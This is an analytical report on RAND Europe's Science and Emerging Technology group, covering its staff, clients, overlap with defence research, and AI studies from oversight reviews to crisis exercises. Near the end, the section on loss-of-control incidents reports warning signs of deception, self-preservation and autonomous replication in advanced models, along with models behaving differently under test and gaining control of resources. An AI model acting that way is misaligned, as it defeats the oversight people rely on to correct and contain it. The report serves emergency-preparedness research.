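# RAND Europe's Science and Emerging Technology group and its work on AI

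## The group, its leaders, its clients and its boundary with defence research

RAND Europe is the European arm of RAND, a non-profit policy research organisation with headquarters in the United States. Governments, international bodies, charities and companies pay it to study public questions from early-years education to nuclear escalation. It lists its three legal entities as a community interest company in Cambridge, an international non-profit association in Brussels and a foundation in The Hague. Hans Pung heads all three. He joined in 2002 and became president in October 2012, when RAND Europe (2012) announced that he would succeed Jonathan Grant. The organisation has about 200 staff, according to a job advertisement that RAND Europe (2026) published in February, though another advertisement two months later gave the number as 180.

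According to RAND Europe's job advertisement for the head of a new Data Science Lab, its research staff work mainly in four groups: Science and Emerging Technology (SET); Health and Care; Education, Employment and Skills; and Defence, Security and Justice. SET has 30 researchers. RAND Europe's *Science and Emerging Technology* page describes the group's purpose as helping clients "maximize the gains" from science and innovation, and limiting unintended consequences through regulation and work with the people affected.

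Two strands of that work bear on AI. The more traditional one is research policy, which covers how funders choose projects, how universities assess research, and whether public spending on science achieves anything. RAND Europe's *Senior Research Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement from April, lists evaluations for the European Commission and for UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British research. It also lists technical support for the UK Metascience Unit, a government team that studies how research works. AI comes into this strand as a tool that scientists use.

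Another strand, emerging technology policy, studies AI itself, alongside biotechnology, quantum technology and virtual reality. RAND Europe's *Research Assistant* notice lists the strand's topics as trust and ethics, public engagement, work and skills, and oversight, meaning the laws, standards, codes and institutions that guide how a technology is developed and used. A third strand covers energy and the environment, including climate risk, food systems and transport. RAND Europe leaves it out of some descriptions of SET, including the February advertisement.

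### Leadership, and whether the group has changed shape

Susan Guthrie, a physicist by training, directs SET, according to her profile at the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (*Dr Sue Guthrie*) and her author page on the higher-education site Wonkhe (*Susan Guthrie*). She came to RAND Europe from an innovation consultancy and a fellowship at the British Parliament's science office, and she researches how funders make decisions and what might replace peer review. Neither page is dated, so it is unclear when she was appointed or whether she still holds the post.

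Her deputy is Salil Gunashekar, whose doctorate is in wireless communications engineering. He joined after a research post at the University of Leicester. CSaP's *Dr Salil Gunashekar* profile, which predates his promotion, describes his work on research evaluation, open science and the Internet of Things for the European Commission and the English health department. He also directs the Quantum Technology Observatory for Policy and Society.

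Sana Zakaria is the senior figure closest to the AI work. She has a doctorate in molecular biology and neurobiology, and she was leading research in SET when the International Science Council published its profile *Dr. Sana Zakaria*. RAND Europe's *Frontiers of Technology Hub* page, which lists publications up to July 2026, gives her title as Director, Emerging Technology and Resilience. That title does not mention SET, so RAND Europe may have renamed the group, split it or moved part of it elsewhere.

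The group seems unlikely to have been renamed. The same page that gives Zakaria's title lists Gunashekar as deputy director of Science and Emerging Technology. RAND Europe recruited to SET under that name in April 2026, and its profile of Alec Ross, a senior analyst, lists several 2026 publications and still places him in the SET team.

A split or a partial move is harder to rule out. RAND Europe now gives Ruth Harris, who had directed the defence group since 2019, the title of executive director for National Security and Data Science. An earlier Delphi Forum biography, *Ruth Harris*, listed more than 40 researchers under her, and the forum's 2026 biography lists around 100. RAND Europe's *Research Staff* directory has 142 entries. If both figures are roughly right, Harris is responsible for most of the organisation's researchers, which seems too many for one group among four and suggests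 a tier of directors above the groups. Zakaria's title would fit such a tier, since it combines emerging technology, a SET subject, with resilience, which the defence group also works on. It would equally fit a new unit beside SET or a senior post inside it. RAND Europe has published no announcement that settles the question, and its listed titles can be out of date. The staff directory still has James Black as deputy director of "Defence and Security", a name the group has since dropped. SET existed under its own name in mid-2026, but Zakaria's formal relation to it is unclear.

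### The hub and its clients

Much of the AI work reaches the public through the Frontiers of Technology Hub, a programme led by Zakaria that draws on staff from several teams. It covers AI, biotechnology and quantum technology, as well as the data, hardware and semiconductors they depend on. Its researchers study each technology's uses and their consequences, who oversees it, how to anticipate future developments, and what happens when technologies converge. Recent projects include a survey of AI in British research, a study of Europe and artificial general intelligence, and a risk index for AI-enabled biological tools. The hub's methods include literature reviews, interviews, crowdsourcing, forecasting and serious games.

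The hub publishes a list of recent clients and collaborators. Sorted by what kind of body each one is, it looks like this:

| Type | Examples from the hub's list |
|---|---|
| British government | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office; Defence Science and Technology Laboratory |
| EU institutions | The European Commission's directorates for communications networks and for research; European Parliament |
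| Other public and international bodies | Research Council of Norway; OECD |
| Foundations | Wellcome; Novo Nordisk Foundation |
| Professional and standards bodies | BCS, the computing profession's institute; British Standards Institution |
| Companies and trade bodies | Microsoft; Salesforce; Digital Science; European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations |

The list is limited evidence of funding because it does not separate clients from collaborators, who may have paid nothing, and it gives no sums. It is also incomplete. It omits the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI and commissions research on its risks, although RAND Europe's project list for autumn 2026 shows the two working together. The list includes Microsoft and Salesforce, which matters to readers of studies on AI regulation because both companies sell AI, but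 it does not show which studies they were involved in.

Most of SET's work seems to be commissioned research, in which a client asks for bids to answer a question and pays the winner. According to the group's job advertisements, research assistants analyse calls for tender, senior analysts write proposals and "win work", and the frontier AI research leader needs the skill to build an "order book of business". For example, the Food Standards Agency, which regulates food safety in most of the UK, commissioned RAND Europe's *The use of AI in the UK food system* to find out where farms and food companies were using AI and what could go wrong, from opaque algorithms to the exposure of trade secrets. RAND Europe does not state on its project page which group carried out the study.

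Gifts work differently because the donor supports a programme or a broad theme and the researchers choose the questions. They can study something no ministry has yet thought to ask about, and the donor's choice of theme matters more. RAND Europe raises money this way too, and its listed support staff include a head of philanthropy. Some arrangements fall in between. *Navigating skills and talent development for quantum technology* (Gunashekar and Chis, 2025), published in April 2025, reports on a roundtable that RAND Europe convened with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which was a partner in the event as well as a listed client.

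The foundation's chief scientific officer, Lene Oddershede, also sits on RAND Europe's Impact and Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers. So does Jessica Cecil, a non-executive director of Digital Catapult, a British innovation body that is also on the hub's list. The board advises on mission, priorities and long-term goals, and RAND Europe does not describe it as having any say over individual studies. Such overlaps are common in policy research, but they are relevant to readers assessing a study done for the foundation or Digital Catapult.

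### The boundary with defence research

The Defence, Security and Justice group, which older sources call Defence and Security, already covers some technology. RAND Europe's *Defence, Security and Justice* page lists topics from strategy and equipment purchasing to technology trends and the resilience of societies. The group's clients distinguish it most clearly. RAND Europe's *Senior Research Analyst / Research Leader* (2026), an advertisement for a post in The Hague, names the Dutch defence ministry and armed forces, the Dutch counterterrorism coordinator, the European Defence Agency and NATO as clients. Some of the work is classified, so the published studies show only part of it.

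SET also tends to ask different questions from defence researchers. It asks how a technology will affect a sector or a population and who should oversee it, while they ask how the technology changes the behaviour of armed rivals. RAND Europe is pursuing the defence questions in a series of linked studies for the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office on strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear-armed states see little to gain from striking first, even in a crisis. One study examines adversarial AI attacks, which are deliberate attempts to make an AI system fail, for instance by feeding it doctored inputs or tampering with the data it learns from. If a military relies on such a system to interpret what its rival is doing, an attack could produce a false picture at a critical moment. The researchers recommend ways to make these attacks less likely and less damaging. Companion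 studies cover new kinds of weapon and the non-nuclear systems through which commanders direct their forces. RAND Europe's project list does not name the group responsible for any of these studies, but their subject places them on the defence side.

In a similar, earlier commission, the defence ministry's AI unit and the Foreign Office asked in March 2024 for a quick study of how military AI might alter the balance between states. Researchers had one month for the resulting RAND Europe study, *Strategic competition in the age of AI*. They cut a longlist of 1,500 sources to about 200, interviewed more than 50 people from governments, NATO, AI companies and universities, and drew on seven workshops or webinars and two parliamentary inquiries.

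They concluded that existing discussion dwelt too much on the battlefield and on a few famous topics, such as autonomous weapons, and too little on slower effects. The dangers they ranked highest were:

- manipulated information that distorts military decisions in a crisis;
- new destructive power for groups that are not states, at worst including biological weapons;
- shifts in the balance between attack and defence that unsettle nuclear deterrence;
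- the possible catastrophic risks of artificial general intelligence.

The study was meant as an initial exploration. A month of reading and interviews is enough to map a field and identify the worries experts share, but not to estimate how likely any of them is to come true. This project page also does not name the group responsible.

The British government published the study as an "independent report", but the RAND Europe team refined its conceptual framework with the two departments that had paid for the study. Such collaboration is common in commissioned research, and it probably made the framework more usable in Whitehall. It also means that the clients influenced how the study divided up the problem, even if they didn't influence the findings.

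The two groups' clients overlap, though. The hub's client list includes the Foreign Office, which pays for the strategic stability programme, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm. The hub also regularly draws on the methods expertise of RAND Europe's Centre for Futures and Foresight Studies, whose head is a deputy director of the Defence, Security and Justice group, according to CSaP's *Erik Silfversten* profile.

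The boundary with defence research is least clear in cyber security. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises, run with AISI and the Canadian institute Mila, in which senior German, Dutch and French officials faced a fictional wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Zakaria is one of its four authors. Another, Henri van Soest, also wrote a report with Ogden, Skelton, the defence group's deputy director James Black and others, which the Policy Commons catalogue files under RAND Europe Defence and Security. The hub's publications include a 2026 study that compares AI agents with humans in offensive cyber operations.

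Biosecurity also has both civilian and military uses. SET recruits specialists in it, and Zakaria has worked with the Ministry of Defence on bioattribution, according to *Sana Zakaria*, a profile published by EBRC, an American engineering biology consortium. Bioattribution means tracing a biological agent to its source, which matters both to public health officials after an outbreak and to a military that suspects an attack. In August 2026 RAND Europe listed a project that identified where health and defence bodies could best work together on the 100 Days Mission, an international effort to have vaccines and treatments ready within 100 days of a new pandemic threat.

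Infrastructure is a third area of overlap. RAND Europe is designing a framework with AISI for monitoring how the adoption of AI affects the resilience of power, transport and other critical systems. Ross, in SET, covers AI in critical infrastructure and co-wrote a 2026 report on AI in supply chains and the insurance risks that follow. Harris's stated topics include both critical infrastructure and supply chains. An operator's dependence on an unreliable model is a different problem from an enemy attack, but the same backup system may be the remedy for both.

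Neither the RAND Europe name on a study's cover nor the subject in its title identifies the group that produced it. The division of labour with defence research is clear for subjects as far apart as research funding and nuclear escalation, but in work on advanced AI the staff, clients and questions all overlap.

### RAND's AI centre and the question of donors

A third unit, the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), belongs to RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, not to RAND Europe. The division studies dangers to whole societies. In March, RAND appointed Matan Chorev, a foreign policy specialist, to run the division (RAND, 2026). CAST grew out of two older centres there, the Technology and Security Policy Center and the Meselson Center. RAND's *Staff* page lists Sella Nevo as CAST's founding director.

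CAST's research is more technical than most of SET's. RAND's page for the centre lists work on the security of AI systems against theft and attack, the computing power and energy that advanced models need, the combination of AI with biology, and "mirror life", a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules. CAST also runs Canary, an initiative with the AI evaluation organisation METR that assesses risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

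Some of CAST's staff work in Europe. CSaP's *Dr Sana Zakaria* profile says that she leads the hub and oversees the Europe-based team of RAND's "AI Technology and Security Policy Center", evidently a version of the name of one of CAST's predecessors. Since the profile uses the old name, it may be out of date, and CAST's leadership page lists no head for Europe. Other staff also work with both CAST and the hub, including Afek Shamir, first author on the table-top report, according to CSaP's *Afek Shamir* profile.

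RAND Europe's recruitment suggests that it intends to strengthen this connection. In the February 2026 advertisement, it sought someone to lead its work on European frontier AI policy in "close collaboration" with CAST, and to plan strategy and raise funds with the senior leaders of both organisations. In its *Senior Research Analyst/Research Analyst (Frontier AI policy)* notice, RAND Europe asks for people who can build models of how AI might cause serious harm and design tests of what it can do. Experience with machine-learning software is an advantage. The job is very different from evaluating a research grant scheme, and it makes part of SET's work similar to CAST's.

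It also brings SET closer to CAST's funding model. RAND describes much of CAST's work as "independently initiated and supported by donors", and donor money for AI research at RAND has drawn criticism. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity, and that RAND staff had helped to draft the Biden administration's executive order on AI. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker whose main backer is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Critics objected that a wealthy donor whose view of AI puts catastrophe ahead of present harms such as discrimination could influence government through an institution that officials regard as neutral.

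RAND routinely defends its independence by stating alongside its publications that every research report is peer reviewed and that none necessarily reflects the opinions of clients or sponsors. It also publishes a list of CAST's funders. These are real safeguards, but they answer only part of the complaint. Peer review can catch a weak argument in a finished study, but it is little help in judging why there are ten studies of engineered pandemics and one of hiring software. A donor could most easily exert influence through the choice of subject, without anyone changing a study's conclusions.

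The criticism concerned RAND in the United States and does not apply to the work that ministries and regulators commission from SET. The Food Standards Agency, for example, chose its question and paid for the study. Any pressure in such work comes from the client, which writes the brief and may or may not offer another contract. The criticism applies more to the frontier AI work that RAND Europe does with CAST, where the February advertisement lists "strong enthusiasm from funders" among the centre's strengths. Even there, each study has to be judged separately, because the same researchers may work on a donor's grant one month and an AISI contract the next.

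## Reviews, consultations and surveys on how AI is governed and used

Most of SET's commissioned studies of technology seem to follow the same routine. Researchers review the existing literature, interview experts, test their conclusions at a workshop or roundtable, and then set out the client's options and make some recommendations. They seldom run experiments or collect data on outcomes. The work takes weeks or months, which suits a ministry that has to take a position on a technology before anyone can evaluate the rules for it.

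### Lessons from ten earlier technologies

RAND Europe was already using this approach in 2019, in a study of cases unrelated to AI. Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research, wanted to know how the UK could lead the world in overseeing new science, and it asked RAND Europe to look at what had been tried in other countries and earlier decades. *Oversight of emerging science and technology* (Gunashekar, Parks and colleagues, 2019) compares ten cases, including India's Green Revolution, the European standard for digital mobile phones, Britain's law on fertility treatment and embryo research, and M-Pesa, the Kenyan service that lets people bank by phone. It also covers the American "crypto-war", in which government agencies sought a way into encrypted messages and a coalition of cryptographers, privacy advocates and companies resisted. The preface credits RAND Europe but does not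 name a group within it.

The researchers emailed 80 experts a link to an open spreadsheet and asked them to add examples. After two weeks, the spreadsheet and web searches had produced 81 examples. Two team members shortened the list, looking for variety and for cases with enough written about them, and the team then chose the final ten jointly with Wellcome. The researchers quickly searched the literature on each case and held ten interviews across the set. At a workshop with Wellcome, they summarised each case in two minutes, wrote its lessons on sticky notes and sorted the notes into themes.

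Gunashekar and colleagues drew eight lessons from those themes. They say oversight should balance benefits against risks and fit the setting in which a technology develops, since no single approach suits every case. Those responsible should act early, anticipate the different paths a technology could take, leave room to adjust the rules, and involve the public. The other two lessons concern collaboration and clear communication.

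Few people would dispute any one of these lessons. They are more useful where they conflict, as the researchers acknowledged they do, because a regulator that acts quickly has less time to consult. One of the ten cases suggests a partial solution. In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority devised a "regulatory sandbox", in which firms can run limited tests of new financial products while exempt from some of the usual requirements. The regulator can then watch a product in use before setting permanent rules.

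The team described its case analysis as "not a rigorous evaluation" and accepted that other examples might contradict the lessons. It also worked with hindsight. The ten cases differ too much to show whether a form of oversight led to a good outcome, because that would require comparing similar technologies with and without it.

Wellcome used the study the same month in its report *A blueprint for dynamic oversight* (Clift, 2019), which urged the British government to make oversight inclusive, anticipatory, innovative and proportionate. Clift drew those principles from a Wellcome consultation, a literature review by UCL Consultants and the RAND Europe cases. This is the clearest documented use of the group's findings by a client, but Wellcome's own role weakens it as evidence of influence. Wellcome had commissioned the cases for this purpose, helped to choose them and taken part in sorting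 the lessons. The blueprint was also only a charity's advice, which the government did not have to follow.

Clift also described the problem that makes such studies useful. Regulators of a new technology must decide before the evidence is complete. Strict rules made too early may tie a technology to an unsuitable regime and stifle an industry, which Clift thought had happened with genetically modified crops in the UK. Rules made too late allow avoidable harm and damage public trust, so waiting for outcome data also carries risks. A government can't learn from a review which rule will work, but it can learn what others have tried and regretted, and whom it has itself failed to consult. That may be enough to rule out some bad options with little effort.

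Wellcome later commissioned a larger study. RAND Europe's *State-of-play and future trends on the development of oversight frameworks*, which Zakaria, Gunashekar and colleagues published in two volumes in 2024, covered four fields:

- engineering biology;
- human embryology;
- neurotechnology;
- organoids, which are small clusters of lab-grown tissue that mimic organs.

The study considered AI only as a research tool. The researchers paired it with data platforms and asked how the two were changing the other four fields and what that meant for oversight. Despite its broad title, the study is therefore a poor source on AI regulation in general. RAND Europe's project page does not name the group responsible for it.

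Besides the usual reading and interviews, the team analysed scientific publications statistically and ran an online exercise with experts. It wrote 16 overviews of oversight in the UK, the US, the EU and international forums, and 12 case studies from around the world, on mechanisms ranging from treaties to codes of conduct. Three of its eight recommendations (involve the public, adapt, anticipate) repeat lessons from the 2019 study. This may be because the lessons are sound or because they are general enough to fit any technology, and neither study tested them against results. A newer and more specific proposal was to create "process maps" to guide people through what the researchers called a labyrinth of oversight mechanisms. A scientist who uses AI to plan work on human tissue, for example, might have to satisfy separate rules on data, ethics and laboratory safety. The researchers found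 gaps in oversight, but part of the problem was that existing rules were hard to find and poorly connected.

### Labels and codes of conduct

By 2022 RAND Europe had applied the same methods to AI itself, in a study for Microsoft of voluntary schemes that companies might adopt. D'Angelo, Flanagan and colleagues divided the schemes into two kinds. Labels and certificates set a standard, and someone, generally an auditor, checks a product against it. Codes of conduct are principles that developers or buyers of AI agree to follow. RAND Europe's project page does not list which group the researchers belonged to.

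Microsoft had an obvious interest in how voluntary schemes compared with binding rules. RAND Europe says that it kept full editorial control, and its researchers listed more challenges (nine) than opportunities (six). Many schemes had yet to gain wide acceptance, the cost of assessment could deter smaller businesses, and too many competing labels might reduce the trust they were supposed to build. The opportunities were mostly things that labels could do, such as build trust and make companies more competitive. Those are reasonable hopes to collect from experts and documents, but nobody had measured whether customers trusted labelled products more or whether that trust was justified.

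The study predates the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft when the team discussed the work with policymakers, researchers and companies at a roundtable in April 2022. The European Commission had considered a voluntary labelling scheme as one option for the law, but the Act instead imposes binding requirements on high-risk systems. Voluntary codes of conduct have a smaller role under Article 95, which requires the EU's AI Office and the member states to encourage codes under which developers of other systems choose to meet some or all of the high-risk requirements. For companies in Europe, labels now matter mainly for products that the binding rules don't cover.

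### Counting the tools for trustworthy AI

*Examining the landscape of tools for trustworthy AI* (Gunashekar, van Soest et al., 2024) gives the fullest account of how such a review works. The British embassy in Washington commissioned the study through the Foreign Office and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) to find out what practical aids to trustworthy AI existed in the UK and the US, and where the two governments might cooperate. Many principles had already been published, but a developer who agreed that a model should be fair still needed a way to check that it was. The researchers counted anything that helped as a "tool", from software to ethical frameworks. Gunashekar worked on the study for SET and van Soest for the defence group.

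The team had about eight weeks, from November 2023 to January 2024, with the end-of-year holidays in the middle. It proceeded in five steps:

1. Three AI experts within RAND suggested where to look and whom to interview.
2. The researchers searched existing databases, notably the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* and DSIT's Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques, along with technology companies' own toolkits and Google. They entered each tool in a spreadsheet with its developer, country, type, aim, stage of development and audience.
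3. They invited 64 experts to add examples to an online template, much as in 2019. Ten responded.
4. They interviewed ten people from universities, industry, government and the voluntary sector, for 30 to 60 minutes each.
5. They looked for patterns in the spreadsheet, compared them with the interviews and drafted recommendations.

The search found 233 tools, of which 163 were American, 66 British and four joint. The researchers sorted them into three categories borrowed from the OECD, and a tool could belong to more than one:

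| Category | What the tools do | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Run code on a model or its data, for example to test for bias | 119 | 37 |
| Procedural | Set out how to evaluate or audit a system | 49 | 38 |
| Educational | Teach staff or the public about trustworthy AI | 16 | 8 |

Microsoft's Counterfit, a technical tool, runs simulated attacks on a model so that engineers can find its weaknesses before an intruder does. Rolls-Royce's Aletheia framework, which the company first wrote for its own use, guides developers and executives through 32 points on social impact, trust, transparency and governance. Many tools (93) aimed at fairness, but only 16 dealt with sustainability.

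Gunashekar and colleagues concluded that the American tools were more technical and the British ones more procedural. For instance, Britain had 13 of the 18 audit processes. One interviewee's comments suggested that weaker American support for certification might explain the difference, but the researchers could not verify this. The choice of sources may also explain part of it. DSIT's portfolio collects techniques for checking and vouching for AI systems, so the researchers were probably more likely to find British procedures than British software. The total of 233 also needs caution, because they counted single tools and whole toolkits alike. The figures contain an error too, as the overall count of 19 educational tools is lower than the American and British counts combined. These problems don't overturn the broad contrast between the countries, but the exact percentages deserve little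 weight. Two colleagues at RAND Europe, Zakaria and Erik Silfversten, reviewed the report's quality.

The researchers did not assess whether any of the tools worked. They recorded that 111 were already in use in several projects, but this is evidence only of adoption. They looked for assessments by others and found very few. One, by the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, examined software for auditing hiring algorithms. It found many of these tools too weak to ensure compliance with UK equality law, partly because they measured bias at a single moment, although its effects need monitoring over time.

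This lack of assessment is the study's most important finding. The study's eight-week search could have missed some evaluations, but the World Privacy Forum's *Risky Analysis*, a separate review of tools from several continents, also found that the tools too often lacked quality assessments. The forum warned that incomplete or ineffective tools can create false confidence. A long catalogue carries the same risk, since a minister who hears that there are 233 tools for trustworthy AI may assume the problem is being dealt with.

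The team recommended that the two governments track new tools, share experience of using them, agree on vocabulary, encourage assessment, work with international bodies, and provide data and computing power to people who build tools. The call for assessment follows directly from the team's findings. The call for agreed vocabulary does too, to a lesser degree, because the team showed that official definitions of fairness differed. The American definition centres on harmful bias and discrimination, while the European Commission's also includes people's ability to contest a decision. The recommendation on data and computing has less evidence behind it. Its premise that high costs were pricing academics out of research is plausible, but it came from two interviewees. The argument for providing data is that developers train large models on nearly everything public, which leaves few unseen examples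 to test them with, and governments hold a good deal of unreleased data.

This study is also dated. The OECD was still adding tools to its catalogue in August 2026, including a toolkit for checking AI agents before release, and RAIUK (2025), a British research programme on responsible AI, described a "growing paradox" as toolkits and frameworks multiplied. In November 2024 the UK government assessed the country's AI assurance industry, the businesses that test and vouch for AI systems. This resembles the study's first recommendation, but DSIT had been supporting the industry for some time and may well have done the assessment anyway. The researchers also reached an audience beyond the embassy by summarising their work in *Circle of trust*, an article on the OECD's AI site. Neither the embassy nor DSIT appears to have published an account of what it did with the recommendations, so the study's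 influence cannot be traced in the way that the 2019 cases can be traced to Wellcome's blueprint.

### What researchers report about using AI

In 2026 the group moved from studying the rules for AI to studying its use. RAND Europe's *AI in research* is the first full run of a national survey of British researchers. It covers how they use AI now, what helps or hinders them, and how policy could support responsible and effective use. The UK Metascience Unit commissioned and paid for the survey, which is part of the government's AI for Science Strategy, and the government expects to repeat it. Gunashekar is on the project team, though RAND Europe does not say which group is responsible. To design the survey, the team reviewed the literature, held a workshop with the Metascience Unit and ran a pilot to test the structure and wording.

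The survey closed on 4 September 2026. RAND Europe has published neither the number of responses nor any results, and in early December it still listed the project as under way. The recruitment method limits what the results can show. Newcastle University's *UK National AI in Research Survey* page invited researchers from every discipline and career stage, including those who never use AI, warned that they might receive the link through several channels, and asked them to pass it on to colleagues. This is a good way to reach a scattered profession, but nobody can know how many people saw the invitation or calculate a proper response rate. The people willing to spend 20 to 25 minutes on a questionnaire about AI are also likely to be those with strong views on it.

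A finding that 70% of respondents use AI every week would not show that 70% of British researchers do. The team could correct for some imbalances, for example by giving historians more weight if too few replied, but it can't easily correct for interest in AI because there are no national figures to weight against. Chugunova and colleagues (2026), in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research*, avoided part of this difficulty in Germany. In June 2024 they invited every employee of two large research organisations, the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society, and received 6,215 complete responses from researchers. Because they knew whom they had invited, they could check that the respondents were broadly representative. However, their survey covered a narrower population, which left out the universities.

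Repeating the British survey would help, because if the organisers recruit in the same way each time, the bias should stay roughly constant and a large change between rounds would probably be real. Comparisons within a round, such as whether chemists name different obstacles from sociologists, are also somewhat safer than national totals. But all the answers are self-reports. Researchers can say fairly reliably which software they use and whether their university pays for it, but they are much less reliable on whether it has improved their work, and some may not admit to uses that colleagues disapprove of. The government can therefore use the survey to learn where researchers feel held back, but to find out whether removing an obstacle improves research, it would have to remove one and measure the effect.

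### Supply chains and cooperation with the Netherlands

RAND Europe lists the 2026 study *Operational reliance on AI in supply chains and emerging insurance risks*, by Alhajjar, Hashem, Ross and Romanosky, but does not state which unit produced it. In its September summary, RAND Europe reported that AI was spreading quickly in supply chains, with hidden dependencies and unclear responsibilities, and that companies, insurers and regulators needed to manage the new risks together.

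Suppose a supermarket forecasts demand with one program and its haulier plans routes with another, and both programs rely on the same underlying model, perhaps without either company knowing. If the model fails, both companies are in trouble on the same day, and an insurer that covers them faces two claims that it had priced as unrelated. A study can uncover such connections by asking companies what they buy and from whom. Estimating how often they will cause losses is harder because it requires a record of past failures, and a fast-spreading technology has not been in use long enough to have one. Here too, the insurer must set a price before the outcome data exist.

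In October RAND Europe summarised a study of practical opportunities for the UK and the Netherlands to cooperate on AI in the life sciences, agriculture and food, and other fields. The summary does not name a sponsor or a unit. The UK government has published a note in which DSIT and the Dutch ministries of economic and foreign affairs state their intention to deepen cooperation in science and technology. Officials who must now decide what to cooperate on are an obvious audience for the study, and a list of areas where the two countries' strengths match is a sensible place for them to start. They would still have to fund a joint project to find out whether it achieves more than the two countries working separately.

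## Crisis exercises, risk assessments and scenarios for advanced AI

Governments have to prepare for AI emergencies that have never happened, so researchers need methods other than reviews and surveys of existing rules and habits. They can observe how officials respond to an invented crisis, score technologies for their potential to cause harm, or combine other people's forecasts into a scenario. RAND Europe's name appears on studies of all three kinds, but some of the researchers belonged to CAST, RAND's largely donor-funded AI centre.

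### The FlowGPT exercises

The table-top exercises that Shamir and colleagues reported in July 2026 are the most concrete example. RAND Europe, AISI and Mila based them on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The published summary credits RAND Europe but does not name the unit responsible.

Germany, the Netherlands and France each had one session, in which 15 to 20 senior officials played members of the Cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company would mean admitting its own failure of oversight and damaging an asset it had called strategic.

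The crisis unfolded in two turns. In the second, the organisers introduced a rival model with the same capabilities, few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download it and run it on their own machines. A government can press a company that runs a model on its own servers to restrict access or cut off a customer, but nobody can restrict access once copies of the model are in circulation. The officials therefore lost the leverage they had in the first turn, and protecting the likely targets became more important.

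The same difficulties came up in all three countries, and participants suggested preparations that would have helped:

| Difficulty during the exercise | Preparation that participants wanted |
|---|---|
| Officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis | Thresholds for escalation, agreed in advance |
| Agencies did not know how exposed critical infrastructure and government systems were | Systematic reviews of cyber defences |
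| The government had only the developer's account of the model's risks | Its own technical capacity to evaluate AI |
| The developer chose what information to share | Structured exchange of information, with public funding and contracts as leverage |
| Broad warnings did little for the organisations most at risk | Specific, practical advice for those organisations |
| International negotiations moved too slowly | Multilateral arrangements that can start quickly |

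Some of these results came from the design of the exercises. The organisers decided that the state had backed the developer and that an open-weight rival would appear, so the exercises are not evidence that a real crisis would take that form. The officials' reactions are the useful evidence, because experienced people in three countries got stuck at the same points, and nobody could have learned that from their contingency plans.

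The groups were small, however, and with only one session per country, national differences cannot be separated from differences between the individual participants. An American series at RAND partly addressed this by repeating a scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a "robot insurgency" scenario in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. Repeating a scenario shows whether a reaction recurs, but not how likely the scenario is.

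The European exercises also did not test the remedies. Participants believed that agreed thresholds would have saved time, and they may well be right. The organisers could test this by giving thresholds to only some groups and comparing how quickly each group acts.

Setting the thresholds would still require measurements that an exercise can't supply. About 25 experts discussed this for biological risks at a 2025 workshop in Paris, which RAND Europe and RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. According to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, they wanted to move from broad hypothetical scenarios to specific, measurable indicators. They favoured "if-then" rules, under which a particular test result triggers a response agreed beforehand. They still thought scenario planning was useful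 for preparedness.

### Loss of control and critical infrastructure

The FlowGPT scenario involved criminals misusing a model, whereas *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examines loss of control. The report defines this as when human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The definition excludes failures of narrow systems, such as a faulty trading program. Zakaria and van Soest are among the seven authors, but the report's summary does not name a RAND unit.

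The researchers considered such incidents increasingly plausible because others had found warning signs in advanced models, including deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. These signs are reasons to prepare, but they can't be used to estimate how often a model with such capabilities would cause an emergency.

The report divides the response into three stages and finds gaps in each. Detection depends mainly on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers, with few independent checks. A model may behave differently in tests than in use, and modified copies of an open-source model may go unmonitored. Experts do not agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best.

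Escalation, the second stage, means passing a warning to people who can act on it. AI companies' safety frameworks were inconsistent on this, and none of the parties had clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The officials in the FlowGPT exercises had the same problem a year later in a different kind of crisis, which makes this the best-supported finding of the two studies.

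The third stage is containment. Firewalls and malware detection are essential, but Somani and colleagues warned that they may not be enough, especially if an AI has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. The report's main recommendations follow the same order:

- **Detection:** governments and developers should agree on a definition and on criteria for recognising an incident, improve the tests, and share information, including on who has large amounts of computing power.
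- **Escalation:** developers should write escalation protocols and practise them. Governments should consider mandatory incident reporting and protect whistleblowers.
- **Containment:** developers should prepare fast, flexible measures and fund research into better ones. Governments should help secure models against theft.

Legislators have since acted mostly on escalation. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, points out that California, New York and the EU now have laws requiring companies to report AI incidents. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the deadlines as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, or 24 hours in California if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's law, which also protects whistleblowers, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. These rules broadly match the RAND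 researchers' recommendations, but there is no sign that the report influenced them.

A reporting rule ensures that someone in government hears about an incident, but it does not settle who then takes charge, what they may order a company to do, or whether the response would work. The Future Society makes this point about the United States, where no federal plan covers a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. China has gone further in its written guidance. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025, which it had drafted before the RAND report came out.

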